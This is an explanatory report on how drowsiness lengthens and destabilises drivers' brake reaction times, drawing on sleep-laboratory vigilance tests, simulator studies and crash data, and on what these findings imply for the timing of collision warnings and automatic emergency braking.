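# Drowsy drivers' reaction times and what they mean for automatic braking

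## What are brake reaction time, drowsiness and automatic braking?

Brake reaction time is the time from when a hazard, or a warning about it, appears until the driver presses the brake. Road engineers use it to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see, and car makers use it to decide how early a warning must sound. Drowsiness is the state between alertness and sleep in which staying awake takes effort. It lengthens the average reaction time and makes any single reaction hard to predict. The same person may brake almost normally at one moment and seconds late, or not at all, at the next. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes itself when a crash is imminent. Its designers have to decide how much of the braking to leave to the driver, and for how long.

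### Noticing, deciding, moving the foot

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US handbook for road safety practitioners, divides the interval into four stages. The driver detects something ahead, identifies it and judges whether it is a hazard, decides what to do, and starts to do it. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, treats the foot movement as a separate component, because the foot has to leave the accelerator, move sideways and press the brake pedal. The car's brakes then need a moment to build up force, and the car keeps approaching the hazard during that delay.

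Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of a driver and adjusted it to match human data. In one run, the simulated driver was following another car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds behind it, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to build up enough evidence to change its plan, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. The researchers set the pedal time in advance, so it is not a finding, but perception and decision account for most of the total, and those are the stages that depend on an alert brain.

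### Surprise, urgency and the start of the clock

Most measured brake reaction times lie between about 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, according to the National Academies. Much of that variation depends on how far the driver expects the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known attempt to establish the values, a review by Green (2000). Green gave 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a driver who fully anticipates the event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but ordinary event, such as the car in front braking, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object entering the driver's path. Summala objected in the same year that these values ignored urgency. If the situation is urgent enough, drivers can respond within a second even to an event they did not expect at all.

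Later measurements support Summala. Schumann and colleagues describe a consistent pattern across studies in which mean response time rises roughly linearly with the time gap to the car in front. Some of this increase comes from drivers choosing to wait. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) describes drivers who braked later when they were further from a traffic light as it turned yellow, probably because they had decided to delay braking. The paper therefore separates the observed response time from a "potential" one, the time in which the driver could have braked without choosing to delay. Only the potential time is relevant to a collision warning.

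Measured brake reaction time depends on when the clock starts as well as on the driver. Visual Expert distinguishes a clock that starts when the hazard first becomes visible from one that starts when the driver first perceives it. The difference is small for someone who is watching the road. For a drowsy driver it may be most of the delay, because a clock that starts at perception leaves out the time when the hazard was visible but the driver had not yet perceived it.

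Markkula and colleagues show how much a measured reaction time can depend on when timing starts. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. Earlier work, which started timing at an event such as the onset of brake lights, had suggested reaction times of 1.5 seconds or more. They instead tracked how urgent each situation had become, and found that braking typically began less than a second after urgency passed a threshold. They excluded 13 events in which the driver's last lapse in watching the road was an eye closure, because the driver might have been drowsy, so their result applies to drivers who were awake.

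Time to collision measures urgency as the number of seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. It equals the distance between the vehicles divided by the closing speed, so a car approaching a stationary van at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away has 2 seconds. Drivers cannot see distance or closing speed directly, but they can see the ratio between them. A vehicle of width W at distance d fills a visual angle of about W/d. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about Wv/d². Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives v/d, which is one over the time to collision. This growth of the image, called looming, is slight until the vehicle is fairly close.

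Some hazards have no obvious starting point. In a University of Leeds driving simulator study, which Schumann and colleagues used to test their model, an oncoming car drifted into the participant's lane. Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the drift to respond, though nothing in the study suggests they were sleepy. Early in the drift, the other car might still have returned to its own lane. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often has no clear event from which to start measuring, and that drivers often act before the event, for instance by slowing for a red light before the car in front does.

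Road engineers still need a single reaction time to design for. According to the National Academies, the "Green Book", the design policy of the American association of state highway officials, recommends 2.5 seconds, which is meant to cover most drivers under most highway conditions. Engineers use it to calculate stopping sight distance, which *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* defines as the distance a car travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. Drivers should be able to see at least that far ahead at every point on the road.

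The 2.5-second value is deliberately generous, which suits road design because a longer view does no harm to a driver who reacts quickly. A warning or automatic brake that allowed as much time would often step in when the driver already had the situation under control. Even 2.5 seconds does not cover every driver. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers for Design of Active Safety* (2014) notes that nearly every study of drivers' reaction times has found a distribution skewed to the right, with many quick responses and a thinner tail of slow ones. That tail is present even when no one in the sample is short of sleep. The National Academies list overtiredness among the things that lengthen reaction time, but leave impairment out of their discussion.

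### What makes a driver drowsy

The European Commission's *Fatigue* (2015) acknowledges that the literature often uses "fatigue", "sleepiness" and "drowsiness" interchangeably. Here, sleepiness and drowsiness both mean a biological need for sleep. Fatigue is the wider loss of performance that comes from long or monotonous work, and it can affect a well-rested person. A distracted driver is attending to something else, such as a phone, and can begin to react once that attention returns to the road, whereas a drowsy driver may be facing the road and still miss what is on it.

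Time awake is the most familiar cause of drowsiness. The European Commission compares the crash risk of driving after 17 hours awake with the risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.05, about twice the normal risk. *Drowsy driving prevention* (Dzierzewski, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), a position statement of the US National Sleep Foundation, cites research that equates four to five hours of sleep in the past 24 with a blood alcohol level of 0.05, and less than four hours with roughly 0.12, well above the usual US limit of 0.08. Sleep loss also accumulates. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) reports that several days of restricted sleep can harm mental performance as much as one or two days without sleep.

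The body clock also affects sleepiness. According to the European Commission, the need for sleep is greatest between about midnight and 4 a.m., with a smaller peak between 2 and 4 p.m. Dzierzewski and colleagues extend the night-time peak to 6 a.m. Someone driving home at 3 a.m. after a full day is therefore sleepy both from the hour and from being awake so long.

Monotonous driving removes the stimulation that helps tired drivers stay alert, though it does not create the need for sleep. On a quiet, unchanging road, driving resembles what psychologists call a vigilance task, in which a person waits for rare and unpredictable signals. When tired people do such tasks, the European Commission describes stretches of normal performance broken by lapses, rather than a steady decline. In a lapse, the person misses a signal or responds very late. Some lapses are microsleeps, unintended episodes of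 sleep that last from a fraction of a second to about 15 seconds. Because performance alternates in this way, a drowsy driver who has just reacted well may not do so the next time. One explanation for the pattern is that people notice they are getting sleepy and make an extra effort, which works for a while.

Researchers often compare drowsy drivers by asking them to rate their own sleepiness. The nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep), and its descriptions mention effort to stay awake only from 8 upward. The scale is quick and needs no equipment, but it depends on people judging themselves well. Kayser and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants slept four or six hours a night for many nights. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then changed little, while their measured performance kept falling.

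PERCLOS measures drowsiness without relying on drivers to judge their own sleepiness. It is the share of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids are nearly closed. Researchers commonly count an eye as closed when the lid covers at least 80% of the pupil. A camera can record PERCLOS without disturbing the driver. Eye signs are not always specific to sleepiness, though. People blink more often when they are fatigued, but Kayser and colleagues point out that they also do so when a task is undemanding or a road is simple.

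### How common drowsy driving is

The National Sleep Foundation's *Drowsy Driving Prevention 2026* (2026) estimates that 61% of U.S. adult drivers, or more than 145 million people, have driven while drowsy at least once, and that nearly 35 million do so at least monthly. The surveys behind the report date from 2024 and 2025 (EconoTimes, *NSF Estimates 61% of U.S. Adult Drivers Have Driven While Drowsy*, 2026). They rely on people recognising that they were drowsy, but about 40% of drivers in the report did not recognise basic warning signs such as head-nodding.

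Designers of automatic braking want to know how many drivers are drowsy at a given moment. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), a report for the US Governors Highway Safety Association, estimates that drivers are drowsy in about 1.57% of ordinary driving. The estimate comes from video of drivers' eyes, recorded in a project in which more than 3,500 volunteers drove instrumented cars between 2010 and 2013. In crashes from the same project, about 9% of drivers were drowsy, nearly six times the share in ordinary driving. For fatal crashes, Macek prefers a modelled estimate of 17.6% for 2017 to 2021. Police reports put the figure at 1.5% in 2023, but officers do not see the driver before the crash, and the impact tends to wake a drowsy driver who survives.

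### From warning to automatic braking

A car with a full set of frontal crash systems measures its distance from whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, usually with radar, a camera or both. As the time to collision shrinks, the car responds in stages.

It starts with a forward collision warning, a sound, light or vibration that leaves the braking to the driver. Here a human reaction time enters the calculation directly. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v, its driver takes a time t to press the brake, and the car then slows at a constant rate a. It covers vt during the reaction and v²/(2a) while braking. Dividing the sum by v gives the time to collision at which the warning must sound:

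time to collision = t + v/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), hard braking at 7 metres per second squared adds about 1.4 seconds to the warning time a driver needs. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs the warning 2.9 seconds before impact, and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs it 3.9 seconds before. If engineers design for 1.5 seconds and the driver takes 2.5, the brakes come on less than half a second before impact. The brakes' own delay makes all these figures slightly worse.

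If the driver presses the brake pedal too gently, many cars add brake force. Markkula and colleagues note from earlier studies that drivers in emergencies often, but not always, brake close to the limit of what the vehicle and road allow, so the added force can help some drivers. It doesn't shorten their reaction time, because it begins only after they press the pedal.

If the driver does not respond, or responds too little, AEB applies the brakes itself. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, began assessing AEB for collisions between cars in 2014 and added pedestrians in 2016 (Taylor, 2024, *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*). When AEB brakes, t drops out of the formula above, leaving the braking term plus the system's own delay. Driver reaction time can still affect how long engineers make AEB wait before braking. An alert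 driver may be about to brake, or to steer, which at higher speeds is often the more feasible way to avoid a collision. The longer the system waits for that driver to act, the less it can slow the car for a driver who never does.

Driver monitoring runs alongside these steps, using sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, distracted or drowsy, for example from long blinks or irregular driving. In many cars it leads only to an alert or a suggestion to take a break. In principle, it could also change when the car warns the driver or brakes.

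Designers of automatic braking can account for differences in reaction time in several ways. They can assume a typical reaction time, which suits most people but leaves the slowest too little room to stop. They can assume a slow one, but this causes more alarms and interventions that alert drivers do not need, and people may learn to ignore them or switch the system off. They can adjust the assumption to the driver's state, if the car can recognise that state reliably. Or they can have the car brake when the physical situation requires it, whatever the driver is doing. No fixed reaction time covers a driver who is asleep, so the case for the last option depends partly on how often drowsy people respond very late or not at all.

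## How long do drowsy people fail to respond in laboratory tests?

Sleep laboratories have timed late and missing responses for decades, mostly with the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT), a ten-minute test in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. Drowsy people's late responses on it range from half a second to 30 seconds. The standard test stops timing a response at 30 seconds, so the upper end of that range partly reflects the test's design.

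### The button test and its time-out

The person watches an empty box on a screen. A counter appears in the box and runs upward in milliseconds until the person presses the button. The reaction time then stays on display for one second. Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing PVT Sensitivity*, list the rules their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania has used for many years. The next counter starts at a random time between 2 and 10 seconds after the last response, so the person cannot time the press in advance. A press with no counter running, or within 100 milliseconds of its start, is a false start. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or longer is a lapse.

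If nobody presses the button for 30 seconds, the counter stops and the computer plays a sound to alert the person. The standard test therefore cannot record a delay longer than 30 seconds, even though a person who reaches that limit might have taken much longer to respond without the sound. Other laboratories sound an alarm sooner, after 10 seconds in *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* and after 5 seconds in *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* (Snipes, Meier and colleagues, 2024). The longest delays depend partly on when the alarm sounds, so it makes little sense to compare them across versions of the test.

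The time-out also affects how many lapses a person can have. A ten-minute test yields about 90 responses, or one every six or seven seconds, according to *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance* by Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges. A 30-second failure to respond takes up the time of four or five signals but counts as only one lapse. Some researchers correct for the lost signals by dividing the number of lapses by the number of signals that appeared, but a 0.6-second response still counts the same as a 30-second failure to respond.

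A single long delay can distort the mean reaction time. If 89 responses take 250 milliseconds each and one takes 30 seconds, the mean is about 580 milliseconds, which is not close to any of the 90 responses. Basner and Dinges compared ten ways of scoring the reaction-time test, using 31 people who stayed awake for 33 hours and 43 who spent only four hours a night in bed for five nights. The number of lapses and the average response speed (one divided by the reaction time) separated sleepy from rested people well, and better than the mean and median reaction times did. Response speed works partly because it reduces the influence of long delays. A quarter-second response has a speed of 4 per second and a 30-second one has a speed of 0.03, so one very long delay barely changes the average. This makes speed good for detecting sleepiness, but it discards most of the information a brake designer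 would want about the slowest responses.

### Where the 500-millisecond threshold comes from

The threshold originated in research on people who were not short of sleep. In 1931 the psychologist A. G. Bills described "blocks" in the work of people doing long mental tasks, which were pauses at least as long as two average responses. According to Dorrian and colleagues, Warren and Clarke applied his method in 1937 to four people who stayed awake for 48 to 65 hours. The longer the participants stayed awake, the more often they had blocks, although at times they still performed as well as they had when rested. In the 1950s researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research called the same pauses "lapses".

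Basner and Dinges write that researchers have historically defined a lapse as a response that takes either at least twice the person's mean or at least 500 milliseconds. The two definitions agree for someone who averages 250 milliseconds. The 500-millisecond threshold is about twice the usual time for a simple button press, but it has no special meaning for driving, where even alert drivers usually need longer than that to brake for something unexpected. The button-press test came later, from a hand-held, battery-powered device that Wilkinson and Houghton built to measure the effects of lost sleep (described in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*).

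### Eighty-eight hours awake

In *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation*, Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges (2001) kept 13 people awake for 88 hours and gave them the ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) every two hours. A comparison group of 15 followed the same schedule but could nap for two hours in every twelve. Compared with the people who napped, those who stayed awake showed a marked rise in both the mean and the standard deviation of reaction times, within each person as well as across the group.

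Dorrian and colleagues reproduce one participant's test results from eight in the evening on each of the four days. After 12 hours awake, the responses were fast and even, with no false starts, or presses made too early. After 36 hours there were occasional lapses and seven false starts. After 60 hours the lapses became more frequent a few minutes into the test. After 84 hours there were many more lapses, some longer than 8 seconds, and 15 false starts. The false starts show that the participant was still trying to respond.

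The fastest responses slowed far less. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, plotted the average reaction time for the fastest tenth of responses and the number of lapses from the same experiment. Both increased with each day of lost sleep and were worse at night than by day. But the group's average for the fastest tenth stayed below 300 milliseconds, even on the last day. Someone who had not slept for three nights could still press the button promptly several times in ten minutes, then fail to respond to the next signal for several seconds.

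Hardly any driver has been awake for 88 hours, but two other results involve more ordinary sleep loss. Doran and colleagues found that once people had been awake for more than 18 hours, their responses became increasingly variable over the course of a single test. Someone who gets up at seven and drives home after one in the morning has been awake that long. The effects of short nights also accumulate. In an experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people who spent four hours in bed for 14 nights in a row ended with nearly as many daytime lapses as people kept awake for 88 hours.

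### Two explanations for the spread

Researchers agree that sleep-deprived people respond erratically, but they have explained it in two ways. The older lapse hypothesis holds that a sleep-deprived person performs normally except during brief drops in arousal. The newer state instability hypothesis holds that the pressure to sleep and the effort to stay awake compete continuously, making performance unpredictable from moment to moment. Goel, Rao and colleagues explain in *Neurocognitive Consequences of Sleep Deprivation* that, on this view, responses between lapses can also slow, false starts occur along with missed signals, and variability increases more than the average response time does.

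Good evidence supported the lapse hypothesis. Williams, Lubin and Goodnow reported in 1959 that as people lost sleep, their worst responses got worse, but between lapses they could still respond almost as well as ever. The pattern held in simple and more complex reaction tests, in 10- and 30-minute tests, and with or without feedback.

Later experiments found that even the fastest responses slow with sleep loss, which the lapse hypothesis does not predict. Dorrian and colleagues cite one in which the fastest quarter of reactions to a sound slowed during 24 hours without sleep, and another in which the fastest tenth of reactions to both sights and sounds slowed during 54 hours. The review *Sleep deprivation and vigilant attention* (2008) lists a general slowing of responses as one of four main findings from twenty years of PVT research. The lapse hypothesis also does not explain false starts,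 because a gap in arousal should produce only missed signals. In the 88-hour experiment, missed signals and false starts rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.85. Doran and colleagues take this as a sign that people were making an extra effort to compensate and had not simply stopped caring. But both kinds of error rise with hours awake and at night, so they would be correlated even if effort played no part.

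What happens just before someone falls asleep during the test bears more directly on the dispute. Dorrian and colleagues examined the six minutes before each person's first 30-second failure to respond, in 14 people awake for 42 hours and 19 awake for 88. Reaction times rose progressively in both groups, whereas the lapse hypothesis predicts normal performance up to the moment of sleep. However, average reaction times can rise gradually even when each person's change abruptly, if those changes happen at different times.

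The state instability hypothesis also predicts that responses vary more the longer people have been awake, near the low point of the body clock, and as a test goes on. Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2011) note in *Dynamics of neurobehavioral performance variability under forced desynchrony* that experiments have supported these predictions when people stay awake beyond their usual hours.

On balance, the evidence favours state instability, mainly because the good responses also slow. The two accounts differ less for braking than the debate suggests, because the fastest tenth of responses in the 88-hour experiment slowed by less than a tenth of a second, whereas the lapses lasted many seconds. State instability does explain why a drowsy driver who has just reacted well may not do so the next time, since sleep and effort are still competing a few seconds later.

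### Eyes open, eyes closed, looking away

A lapse on the PVT is a late button press, and quite different behaviours can cause it. In *PVT lapses differ according to eyes open, closed, or looking away* (2010), Anderson, Wales and Horne filmed 24 healthy young adults taking 30-minute versions of the test at 10 pm and 4 am during a night without sleep. In one condition, a television beside them, at a right angle to the screen, showed a popular programme. The researchers sorted each lapse by what the person's eyes and head were doing.

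People lapsed with their eyes open, with their eyes closed, or with their head turned. Lapses with the eyes open were the most common, and all three kinds became more frequent as people got sleepier. The television caused more lapses with the head turned, especially when people were sleepy, so drowsiness and distraction can add to each other. Sleepiness changed the length of lapses with the eyes closed or the head turned, but had little effect on the length of those with the eyes open.

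The length of a lapse was a fair guide to its cause. During a lapse of 500 to 549 milliseconds, the eyes were 95% likely to be open. At 1,217 milliseconds they were equally likely to be open or closed, and beyond 2,669 milliseconds they were 95% likely to be closed. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* builds on this result by counting every response slower than 3,000 milliseconds as a "behavioral microsleep", without looking at the eyes. The cut-offs come from 24 people in their early twenties, seated in one laboratory, and may shift in other settings.

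Snipes and colleagues found signs of such a shift. They tested 18 young adults when rested and again after a night of four hours' sleep followed by about 20 hours awake. Participants sat in the dark in an armchair with a footrest, facing a projection on the wall. Lapses on the PVT rose from 3% of trials to 10%. After the long day, lapses with the eyes open made up 4% of trials, so more than half of the lapses happened with the eyes closed. Snipes and colleagues read the earlier study as showing a share of about a tenth, and they suggest that their sleep-inducing surroundings explain the difference. A driver on a dark motorway also sits in a comfortable seat with little to look at, though steering gives the driver more to do than watching a wall.

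The same participants did a second test, the lateralised attention task. They kept their eyes on a central mark while one half of the screen was lit. Every 2 to 10 seconds, a faint grey circle appeared somewhere in the lit half and shrank to nothing within half a second. Lapses, defined as no response within a second, rose from 12% of trials when participants were rested to 33% after the long day, when 22% of trials were lapses with the eyes open. This task is harder than the first, which explains part of the difference in lapse rates. Even when rested, participants missed about 26% of the circles farthest from the central mark, compared with 1.3% of the nearest.

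The remaining difference comes from how the tests treat a signal that goes unnoticed. The PVT counter stays on the screen, so a person who drifts off for a second still sees it and the test records a delay, whereas the circle disappears and the test records a miss. A stopped car ahead is more like the counter, since it stays in view and its image grows. A pedestrian at the edge of the road is more like the circle, at least until they step in front of the car. The PVT probably overstates how well sleepy people notice things outside the centre of their view.

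### From a microsleep to sustained sleep

The shortest episodes of actual sleep are microsleeps. *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* (D'Ambrosio, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) defines them as episodes of up to 15 seconds in which a scalp recording of brain activity shows the pattern of the lightest stage of sleep. The limit is 15 seconds because technicians score sleep in 30-second blocks and count an episode that fills more than half a block as ordinary sleep. Closed eyes and a nodding head often accompany a microsleep but are not part of the definition, because some microsleeps occur without them. A camera that looks only for closed eyelids will miss those.

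Not every lapse is a microsleep, and part of the brain may be able to sleep while the rest is awake. D'Ambrosio and colleagues review experiments on rats that had been awake for a long time, in which small groups of nerve cells briefly fell silent, as they do in deep sleep, while the animals were up and moving. The rats were worse at reaching for food when this happened in areas that control movement. In patients who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons, single cells responded more weakly and later just before a lapse on the PVT. Such local sleep might explain why a person with open eyes can look straight at a signal and not react. Scalp recordings by Snipes and colleagues offer limited support. After the long day, lapses followed 33% of the largest bursts of theta waves (slow waves that increase with time awake) and 23% of the smallest, but most bursts had no visible effect on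 behaviour.

Goel and colleagues describe lapses as periods of no response that last from half a second to many seconds. As lapses become more frequent they also become longer, and one can eventually become what they call a full-blown sleep attack, from which the person does not recover without help. Trying to stay awake doesn't remove the need for sleep, so a person who recovers from a lapse is as close to sleep as before. After a night without sleep, a healthy adult who lies down during the day falls asleep within a minute or two on average, then reaches deep sleep in half the usual time.

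In a study by Dorrian and colleagues, 14 people were tested every two hours through 42 hours awake. The study compared the times when they failed to respond for 30 seconds with the times of 4,333 road crashes in which investigators judged that the driver had been asleep and not drunk. Both the failures and the crashes became more common through the night and peaked between seven and eight in the morning. This supports the idea that the test measures the same impairment that causes the crashes, but with only 14 people tested, it shows only that the two follow a similar pattern over the day.

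Sleepiness ratings also rose in the tests before the one in which a person first fell asleep. Dorrian and colleagues conclude that even very sleepy people have some awareness that sleep is coming before they fall asleep at a computer task. But knowing they are sleepy does not mean they can predict the minute when they will first fail to respond for a long time.

### Why some people lapse far more than others

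After the same number of hours awake, some people lapse constantly and others hardly at all. To find out whether this is a stable trait, researchers deprive the same people of sleep more than once and split the variation in their results into two parts, the variance between people and the variance between one person's repeated sessions. The share that belongs to stable differences is

between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

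The best-known estimate is that individual vulnerability explains 58% of the overall variance in lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), which Mathew, Strayer and colleagues (2021) cite in *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*. Van Dongen (2004) describes the study behind it. Ten people stayed awake for 40 hours on two occasions, and the researchers counted how many more lapses each person had in the last ten hours than at the same clock times a day earlier. The estimate is probably too low, because participants could move around and talk to others in only one of the two sessions, which made each person's two results differ more than they otherwise would have.

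In a more careful experiment, Van Dongen then kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, once after a week of six hours a night in bed and twice after a week of twelve. Across the two sessions that followed long nights, differences between people accounted for 67.5% of the variance in lapses (286 between people and 138 within). The standard deviation was about 17 lapses per 20-minute test between people and about 12 between one person's sessions. Short nights in the week before did not explain the differences between people, and neither did age, sex, usual sleep length or personality.

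These percentages describe how much people differ under identical sleep loss in a laboratory, not the chance of a lapse. Performance also varies a good deal within the same person. No simple trait predicted who was vulnerable, and asking people how sleepy they feel does not help much either. In Van Dongen's analysis, self-rated sleepiness and performance on the PVT fell into separate clusters, so the person who feels sleepiest may not be the one who lapses most.

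People also differ in how they respond to milder sleep loss. Mathew and colleagues limited 15 young men to five hours in bed a night for five nights. The rise in lapses per test averaged 4.4, with a standard deviation of 4.7. In the statistical model, the more vulnerable men got markedly worse and the less vulnerable showed no reliable change. A car designed for the average sleepy driver would be too cautious with some of these men and not cautious enough with others.

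### What a button test can and cannot tell about braking

The PVT measures the ability to keep paying attention and respond promptly to a signal, which braking also requires. Dorrian and colleagues also point to a close correlation between lapses on the test and the share of time that drivers' eyelids are slowly closing at the wheel. However, they warn that laboratory tests are not absolute indicators of performance outside the laboratory. A test may correctly show that someone is getting worse without showing how late that person would brake.

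Delays on the PVT are too short to stand in for braking delays. A participant knows that a signal will come within ten seconds, knows exactly what it will look like, and has a finger on the button. A driver may go for months without an emergency, has to judge whether the thing ahead is a hazard, and must move a foot between pedals. Lapses, however, could be more common in the test than on the road, because ten minutes of watching an empty box is duller than most driving, a missed signal does no harm, and nothing in the laboratory resembles a horn, a rumble strip or brake lights getting closer.

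Lapse counts also understate the risk that a hazard will begin while a person is not responding. If a person responds promptly for ten minutes except for a single silence of 30 seconds, the lapse rate is just over 1% of signals, but the silence fills 5% of the time. Because a hazard can begin at any moment, the chance that it begins during the silence is about four times the lapse rate. Many researchers report only lapse counts, without the durations needed for this calculation.

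No formula converts a PVT result into a braking delay, so brake designers should not treat the 500-millisecond threshold or the 30-second time-out as a driver's reaction time. Researchers have to measure braking delays in people using a brake pedal, in a simulator or on the road.

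## How much later do drowsy drivers brake in simulators and on the road?

In a simulator, a night without sleep lengthened young drivers' average braking time by almost half a second and more than doubled the differences between drivers. In real cars on test tracks, sleepy participants failed to act in time in roughly two of every five drives, and a safety driver had to brake for them. The track experiments did not time the participants' own braking, so the measured delays come mainly from simulators.

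### Braking after a night without sleep, or after wine

Lowrie and Brownlow (2020), in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, tested 30 volunteers (19 women and 11 men, average age 21) in three simulator sessions several weeks apart. The participants came to one session rested. Before another, the researchers woke them at 7 a.m. and kept them awake for 24 hours. For the remaining session, they came rested and drank enough white wine to reach an average of about 26 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. This was slightly above the Scottish drink-drive limit of 22 micrograms, which is equivalent to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood.

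Researchers compare drowsy driving with driving at the drink-drive limit because there is no legal limit for sleepiness. Skorucak, Hertig-Godeschalk and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatically Detected Microsleep Episodes in the Fitness-to-Drive Assessment* that nobody can yet measure a driver's sleepiness at the wheel accurately enough to set one.

The simulator was simple, with an adjustable seat, a gaming steering wheel and pedals, and a 19-inch monitor. In the reaction test, participants drove along a five-lane road under signs with instructions to brake or change lane, and the software timed each response. There were no hazards on the road, so the rested average of 1.67 seconds is the time people took to read an instruction and follow it. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the times themselves.

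| Condition | Mean braking time (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Mean lane-change time (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 1,667 | 276.5 | 2,785 | 457.6 |
| After 24 hours awake | 2,131 | 665.9 | 3,580 | 1,371 |
| After alcohol | 1,755 | 325.5 | 2,928 | 566.3 |

Sleep loss increased the mean braking time by 464 milliseconds (28%), while alcohol increased it by 88 milliseconds (5%). The standard deviation rose to 2.4 times its rested value after sleep loss, but rose by less than a fifth after alcohol.

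Lowrie and Brownlow do not say whether their standard deviations describe variation between drivers or between single responses. They almost certainly describe drivers, because the statistical tests compare the same 30 people across conditions, which requires one score per person. The same results table also gives standard deviations for sleepiness ratings, and each person gave only one rating per test. The figure of 665.9 milliseconds therefore measures how much average times varied between drivers.

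Single responses must have varied at least as much. If every driver contributes the same number of responses, then

variance of all responses = variance between drivers' averages + average variance within each driver's responses

The last term cannot be negative, and the previous section gave good reason to think that it grows when people are sleepy. A driver who alternates between 1.5 and 4 seconds has the same average as one who always takes 2.75, so an analysis of averages cannot distinguish them. We can therefore learn little from the simulator results about the slowest individual responses.

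They do reveal something about how unevenly sleep loss affects people. If a night without sleep had added 464 milliseconds to everyone's time, all the averages would have moved together and the standard deviation would have stayed at 276.5. Suppose instead that the added delay varies from person to person and does not depend on how fast the person was when rested. Its spread is then

√(665.9² − 276.5²) ≈ 606 milliseconds

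This rough figure is larger than the average delay of 464 milliseconds. If the delays followed a symmetrical bell curve, more than a fifth of the drivers would have braked faster after a night without sleep than after a normal one. A lopsided distribution is more plausible, with many drivers braking slightly later and a few braking well over a second later. Lowrie and Brownlow saw similar unevenness directly, as some participants had microsleeps and drove very badly while others were much less affected. In a separate steering test, one sleep-deprived participant fell asleep at the wheel and veered off the road.

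After each round of tests, the participants drank a coffee with 60 to 85 milligrams of caffeine and repeated the tests. The sleep-deprived drivers then rated themselves less sleepy and more fit to drive, but their mean braking time barely changed (2,149 milliseconds) and the standard deviation rose to 790 milliseconds. The dose may have been too small, or the retest may have come too soon for the caffeine to work.

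The comparison with alcohol has several weaknesses. The researchers did not randomise the order of the sessions, so practice could have affected the results, although they argue that it would have made sleep loss look less harmful than it is. The sleep-deprived session began at about 7 a.m., close to when sleep-related failures peaked in the laboratory, so the time of day may explain part of the delay. The researchers also report that alcohol did not significantly slow braking, but their results table gives a p-value of 0.03, which is below their significance threshold of 0.05.

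Alcohol also affects more than braking time. According to research that Lowrie and Brownlow cite, drivers at the Scottish limit judge speed and distance less well and take more risks, and a test of obeying signs would miss most of that. A fair reading is that 24 hours awake slowed braking far more than a level of alcohol at which Scottish law forbids driving, and that the slowing varied much more.

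### Responses to a drifting car

Tests that prompt drivers to brake only now and then yield few responses per person, so researchers often use a lane-keeping task, in which the simulated car drifts sideways at unpredictable moments and the driver steers it back. Fonseca, Kerick and colleagues (2018), in *Brain Network Changes in Fatigued Drivers*, used the task with 17 students in Taiwan over five months. A wrist-worn device tracked each student's sleep, and the researchers called students in on days when its score put them in a normal, reduced or high-risk band of fatigue. Each session simulated 30 minutes of night driving at a constant 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). The car drifted to the left or right every 7 to 12 seconds, and the software measured the time from the start of the drift to the start of the driver's response. If the driver did nothing, the car hit the kerb and carried on without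 alerting the driver.

That design has an advantage over a button test with an alarm because nothing wakes the driver, but the analysis loses much of that advantage. Fonseca and colleagues divide each response time by the average of the fastest tenth in the same session, so a ratio of 2 means twice as slow as the driver's best. They then convert the ratio into a performance score with a curve that flattens as responses get slower. A ratio of 2 scores about 1.9 and a ratio of 4 scores about 3.1, but every ratio above about 9 scores 4, the maximum. For a driver whose fastest responses average 0.7 seconds, delays of 7 and 12 seconds therefore receive the same score.

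The researchers had a sound reason for this. They wanted to study how recorded brain activity changes as people go from alert to drowsy, and a few very long delays would have dominated the statistics. Dividing by the fastest responses also removes differences between people who are naturally quick or slow. But the result is an index of drowsiness, and nobody can recover the length of the longest delays from it.

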